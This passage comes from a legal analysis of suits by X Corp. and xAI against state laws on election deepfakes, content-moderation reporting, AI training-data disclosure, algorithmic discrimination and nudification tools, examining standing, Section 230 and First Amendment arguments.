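There is also a good argument that she demanded too much, because *Susan B. Anthony List* requires only that the planned conduct be arguably illegal. The Eighth Circuit applied a similar idea to mental states in 2011, in an earlier appeal in *281 Care Committee*. The plaintiffs there denied any plan to lie about ballot questions, but the court let them sue because someone could reasonably interpret their planned statements as recklessly false.

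X Corp. could make the same point about intent. An opponent who sees a damaging fake stay up on a site owned by a partisan billionaire may well accuse the site of wanting to influence the election, whatever its terms of service say. But the ballot-question plaintiffs were campaigners who openly wanted to win, while X Corp. told the court that it had no preference, so a judge can reasonably ask for some fact that would make the accusation plausible.

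The meaning of intent is open to dispute. Provinzino looked for a specific intent on X Corp.'s part, but under section 609.02 of Minnesota's criminal code, a person acting "with intent to" cause a result need only believe that the act, if successful, will cause it. Suppose Lind's lawyers send X proof that the hospital recording is fake, along with polling that shows she is losing the election because of it. X's staff believe both but leave the clip up because company policy is to let users reply. They may not want Lind to lose, but a prosecutor could still argue that they knew the clip was fake and believed that keeping it up would influence the result.

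X Corp. could answer that leaving a user's post in place is not dissemination. Yona also reads the law as covering people who share deepfakes, not platforms that fail to remove them. Rozenshtein thought it "arguably applies to platforms". This disagreement among informed readers about coverage strengthens the case for letting X Corp. sue.

A state court hearing a prosecution would not have to follow Provinzino's view of section 609.771. Ellison might struggle to charge X on similar facts after persuading her that the company lacked the required intent, because courts sometimes bar a party that won with one position from later taking the opposite one. County attorneys, city attorneys and candidates did not make that argument. Lind could ask a state judge for an injunction against X in the last days of the campaign, and she would not have to prove her case beyond a reasonable doubt.

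X would then raise Section 230 as a defence and would probably win. The cost and pressure of fighting an urgent case during voting are therefore a bigger practical risk to X than a conviction, and X could avoid them by deleting the clip, which would take a few seconds. Even a federal judgment against Ellison would not have removed that risk completely, because X Corp. sued only him and the judgment would not bind a candidate with her own right to seek an injunction.

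X Corp. had an easier case against California's AB 2655, which it defeated under Section 230 in August 2025, because that law placed duties directly on large platforms. Minnesota's law creates a general crime that applies to any "person", so it is harder for a platform to show in advance that it will be a defendant.

### The amended complaint

The end of the *Kohls* appeal in February 2026 removed the original reason for the stay. X Corp. amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Ellison asked the court to dismiss it. He argued that X Corp. still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

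To overcome that argument, X Corp. needs facts about itself more than further criticism of the statute. Evidence that it received reports of particular deepfakes and chose to leave them up would help show knowledge. Evidence that a prosecutor or candidate had threatened it would help show a risk of enforcement. Yona reported that the original suit accused Ellison of a personal vendetta against X and Musk, but hostility alone would not make the company's conduct illegal. Intent remains the hardest element to show, because X Corp. has to make an accusation against itself plausible without admitting it.

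Ellison also faces a difficulty, because a bare assurance that he does not intend to charge X should carry little weight. Provinzino gave none to a similar assurance from a county attorney in *Kohls*. A formal policy that the statute does not apply to platforms hosting users' posts would be much stronger evidence, at least for his own office.

The same problem could defeat X Corp.'s constitutional claims, since they rest on the same fear of prosecution. The company could try to show a separate injury by proving that the law had already made it remove lawful posts, but that would be hard to reconcile with its claim that it leaves deepfakes to its users. As of early December 2026, after another election with the law in force, no hearing or ruling on Ellison's request had been reported.

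## Other suits by Musk's companies against state laws

X Corp. and xAI, the Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, have sued over other state laws. xAI owns and operates X, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The table lists six of these suits, starting with X Corp.'s.

| Law | Plaintiff | What the law requires | Legal grounds | Latest known result |
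|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 587 | X Corp. | Report to the state on content moderation | First Amendment | Appeals court ordered an injunction in 2024; settled in 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | X Corp., with others | Remove or label election deepfakes | Section 230, First Amendment, vagueness | Permanently blocked in August 2025; on appeal |
| New York Stop Hiding Hate Act | X Corp. | Report to the state on content moderation | First Amendment | Pending in late 2025 |
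| California AB 2013 | xAI | Publish a summary of AI training data | First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments | Injunction refused; on appeal |
| Colorado AI Act | xAI | Prevent "algorithmic discrimination" | First Amendment, interstate commerce, due process, equal protection | Enforcement paused by agreement in April 2026 |
| Minnesota nudification ban | xAI | Stop users making fake nude images of real people | First Amendment | Injunction refused, then granted on appeal in October 2026 |

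### California's election-deepfake laws

In September 2024, California enacted AB 2655 to regulate how platforms handled deepfakes posted by other people. The law covered websites, apps, search engines and social networks with at least a million users in the state. Each had to give Californians an easy way to report "materially deceptive content", which the law defined much as Minnesota defines a deepfake. Platforms had to respond within 36 hours of a report and take any required action within 72 hours of it.

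In the 120 days before an election, the platform had to remove a clip that falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something and was reasonably likely to hurt the candidate's reputation or chances. It also had to find and remove copies of the clip. Earlier in the campaign, or if the clip appeared in certain advertisements, the platform only had to label it.

These duties applied only if the platform knew that the clip met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact, but a user's report would often give it that knowledge. The duties applied even if the platform did not intend to influence the election, so X Corp. did not face the problem of intent that it later faced in Minnesota.

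Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's response could sue for an order to remove or label the clip, and so could state and local prosecutors. Nobody could sue a platform under the law for removing too much. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) makes the same complaint about incentives as the company's Minnesota suit, and adds that X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year and that California's 2026 elections involved at least 866 people whom the law counted as candidates.

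The brief also gives an example of a clip that would have been hard to judge. In August 2024, Kamala Harris's campaign account posted five seconds of JD Vance saying that Republicans were sometimes anti-union. Vance had said every word in the clip, but the account cut it just before he exempted himself and Donald Trump. A moderator would have had 72 hours to decide whether the edit made the clip a false record of what he said.

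Judge John Mendez ruled for X Corp. and the video platform Rumble on August 5, 2025, relying only on Section 230. California accepted that both companies were online services and that their users had supplied the clips, so the remaining question was whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because publishers decide whether to take something down and adding a label resembles editing. Section 230 also barred the duty to accept reports, since that duty existed to support the removal and labeling duties.

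Mendez also held that the reporting duty conflicted with a separate immunity in subsection (c)(2)(B), which protects services that give users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the provision protects a service for "action taken" to supply such tools, while California was penalising services that failed to supply them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has also let plaintiffs pursue a claim that Twitter's design made child sexual abuse images too hard to report. It did so in *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), which X Corp. cites for the rule that removing posts is publishing. A simple duty to accept and answer reports might therefore survive, but Mendez held that no part of AB 2655 could be separated from the rest.

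The judgment permanently bars California from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble. The state then agreed with the other plaintiffs, including Christopher Kohls and the satirical site Babylon Bee, not to enforce it against any service with Section 230 immunity, so it can now enforce the law against almost no one.

California appealed in case No. 25-6138 and, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, presented its arguments to the Ninth Circuit in January 2026. The state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as editors because it gives them no editorial discretion. X Corp. replies, much more persuasively, that taking away a publisher's choice regulates it as a publisher, and that staff would still have to decide which clips were satire.

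California's argument that platforms need only respond to reports, not monitor everything users post, is stronger. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ban on taking bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals, partly because the websites could comply without monitoring their listings. But AB 2655 expressly orders removal, and the duty to find copies looks a lot like monitoring. California also argues that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute rather than for publishing. Accepting that argument would let any state avoid Section 230 by putting its rule in a statute.

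X Corp. filed its brief on March 11, 2026. Eleven outside briefs supported the challengers, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents the company. No argument or decision in the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

Mendez did decide a First Amendment challenge to a companion law, AB 2839, on August 29, 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, he ruled for Kohls and his fellow challengers, not for a Musk company. AB 2839 restricted the people who distribute deceptive election material, so it is closer to Minnesota's law than AB 2655 is. Mendez accepted that the state could apply AB 2839 to defamation and fraud. But he found it "so elastic that it penalizes wholesale categories of speech", in a passage that Goldman quotes, and concluded that its unconstitutional uses would regularly outweigh its constitutional ones. *Moody* requires that comparison in a facial challenge, so the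 ruling shows that challengers can still win one.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In May 2026, Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The bill passed the House 132–1 and the Senate 65–0, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate a realistic image of an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph of an identifiable person. The entry *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* in AI Challenge Watch, a lawyer's case tracker, puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation, and press reports describe that figure as the maximum. Victims can also sue for damages.

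xAI sued Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Its only legal theory is the First Amendment. Section 230 would probably have been a poor fit, because Grok generates the images itself.

xAI says the ban is overbroad and could reach pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports the company's calculation that a business whose users made 100,000 forbidden images would owe $50 billion, which assumes the maximum penalty for every image. xAI also objects that a provider is liable for what users create even when it has safeguards, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, and that the law can reach some consensual images.

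The Minnesota Attorney General's Office has answered mostly by describing the harm. It opens its July brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion*, by mocking xAI's portrayal of its image tool, Grok Imagine, as something kindergarten teachers use to make dinosaur colouring pages. In a later statement, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the office cited an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

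Those numbers are a strong reason to have some law, but a much weaker response to the charge that this one is too broad. Sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, so a state could ban tools for making them without restricting pictures of adults in swimsuits. xAI does not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing fake nudes of real people. The dispute is over how much lawful imagery the ban covers, which no court has yet examined.

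Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. Frank's *Order* (2026) cites Provinzino's ruling on delay in *Kohls* with "Cf.", a signal that a case supports the point by analogy. The analogy is loose because Franson had waited far longer and challenged a law already in force, while xAI asked before the ban took effect. But xAI had left the court three days to rule on its motion, and Frank had less reason to excuse such short notice from a company with its own lawyers and plenty of warning.

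The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Frank still denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. He again relied on the delay and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

By then xAI had changed Grok's image tools for Minnesota users, which eWeek describes as another problem for its request. A company that has already complied has little reason to fear a penalty. But the change could also support the request if it disabled lawful uses, because users would then have lost speech that the suit is meant to protect.

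xAI appealed the same day. Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on September 9. On October 2, however, the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction that he had refused, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota cannot enforce the ban while the order stands, and no later ruling had been reported by early December.

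The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It can be reconciled with the same court's decision in *Kohls* eight months earlier, because xAI's delay was much shorter, it sued before the law took effect, and it faces far larger penalties. The order shows that a three-month delay does not necessarily prevent a party from getting temporary relief in the Eighth Circuit, but it is not a reliable indication of whether the ban is constitutional.

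Ellison has asked Frank to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI lacks standing and that the law is valid. Frank put that request on hold on September 1. Standing should be easier for xAI to show than it was for X Corp., because the ban applies directly to companies that offer tools like Grok Imagine, whether or not they want to influence anyone.

### Laws on disclosure and discrimination

X Corp.'s other two suits concern content moderation, not AI specifically. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X Corp. sued in 2023, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak on contested subjects.

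A district judge refused an injunction, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered one against the core reporting provisions. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had warned the court about the effect on publishers, Judge Anthony Johnstone asked whether California could make "the San Francisco Chronicle's op-ed page" explain its plans for ideological balance. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

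New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, signed in December 2024, imposes similar reporting duties. X Corp. sued in June 2025 and relied heavily on its California victory, which does not bind New York's federal courts. The case was still pending in late 2025.

xAI is now testing how far the AB 587 ruling extends to AI. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued three days before that date. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without compensation, treats those secrets as property. xAI also says that the law compels it to speak.

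The trial court refused a preliminary injunction. In May 2026, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied in July that the facts companies must disclose help customers choose between AI products and are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

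Whether the disclosures count as commercial speech matters because courts are more tolerant of laws that make businesses state plain facts about their products. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the AB 587 reports as commercial speech because they made companies reveal their opinions on what counts as hate or disinformation. A list of datasets calls for much less opinion, so California has a better argument this time. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports the state in the appeal and says on its page *xAI v. Bonta* that the law does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The separate trade-secret claim depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" has to contain. The institute's page lists the briefing as ongoing.

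Colorado's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, requires developers and users of AI systems in sensitive areas to disclose information and guard against algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act would make developers change their models' answers to fit the state's preferred viewpoints, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It argued that the act violates equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome by race and sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

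xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the act. On April 27, a magistrate judge shielded xAI from penalties for violations up to 14 days after any ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI thus got the relief it most needed without a judge accepting any of its constitutional arguments.

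### Whether the suits form one strategy

The case for a common strategy is strongest for X Corp. Cahill represented the company against AB 587, AB 2655 and New York's act. In its AB 2655 brief, X Corp. says that the state can punish a platform "for censoring too little, but not for censoring too much", and it makes nearly the same argument in the Minnesota complaint. After its win on AB 587, the company challenged a similar law in another state, and it brought the Section 230 claim against Minnesota five months after suing over AB 2655. X Corp. is following a plan of some kind, since it repeats its arguments from state to state with the same outside lawyers.

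The evidence connecting xAI's suits with X Corp.'s is weaker. Common ownership makes coordination easy, and both companies publicly say they are defending free expression against state control, but any technology company would naturally say that about a law it dislikes. The timing also differs, since xAI filed two of its three suits within a week of the challenged law's effective date, while X Corp. sued Minnesota almost 21 months after the deepfake law took effect.

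The legal theories differ more. X Corp.'s best argument is that its users, not the company, provide the content. xAI cannot easily argue this about images its own model generates, and its other suits rest on trade secrets, interstate commerce and equal protection. Both companies object to being held responsible for what users do with their services, but xAI has no equivalent of Section 230 to use as a defence.

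Others make the same arguments as Musk's companies. Rumble makes the Section 230 argument in a separate brief by the conservative legal group ADF (2026), and the trade association NetChoice supports both platforms. The Justice Department's support for xAI is consistent with the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, which does not depend on who the plaintiff is.

The evidence supports describing X Corp.'s suits as a repeated legal campaign and xAI's as a newer, looser series, but it does not show that anyone planned the two together. Both companies make a free-speech argument. This argument is strongest where a state makes a company judge political speech quickly and penalises only one kind of mistake, as AB 2655 did. It is weaker against AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose facts about a product. Its strength against the nudification ban depends on how much lawful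 imagery the ban forbids.

Courts accepted X Corp.'s central argument against both California laws it challenged. xAI has obtained delays in Colorado and Minnesota, but no court has yet accepted its constitutional arguments in any of its three suits.
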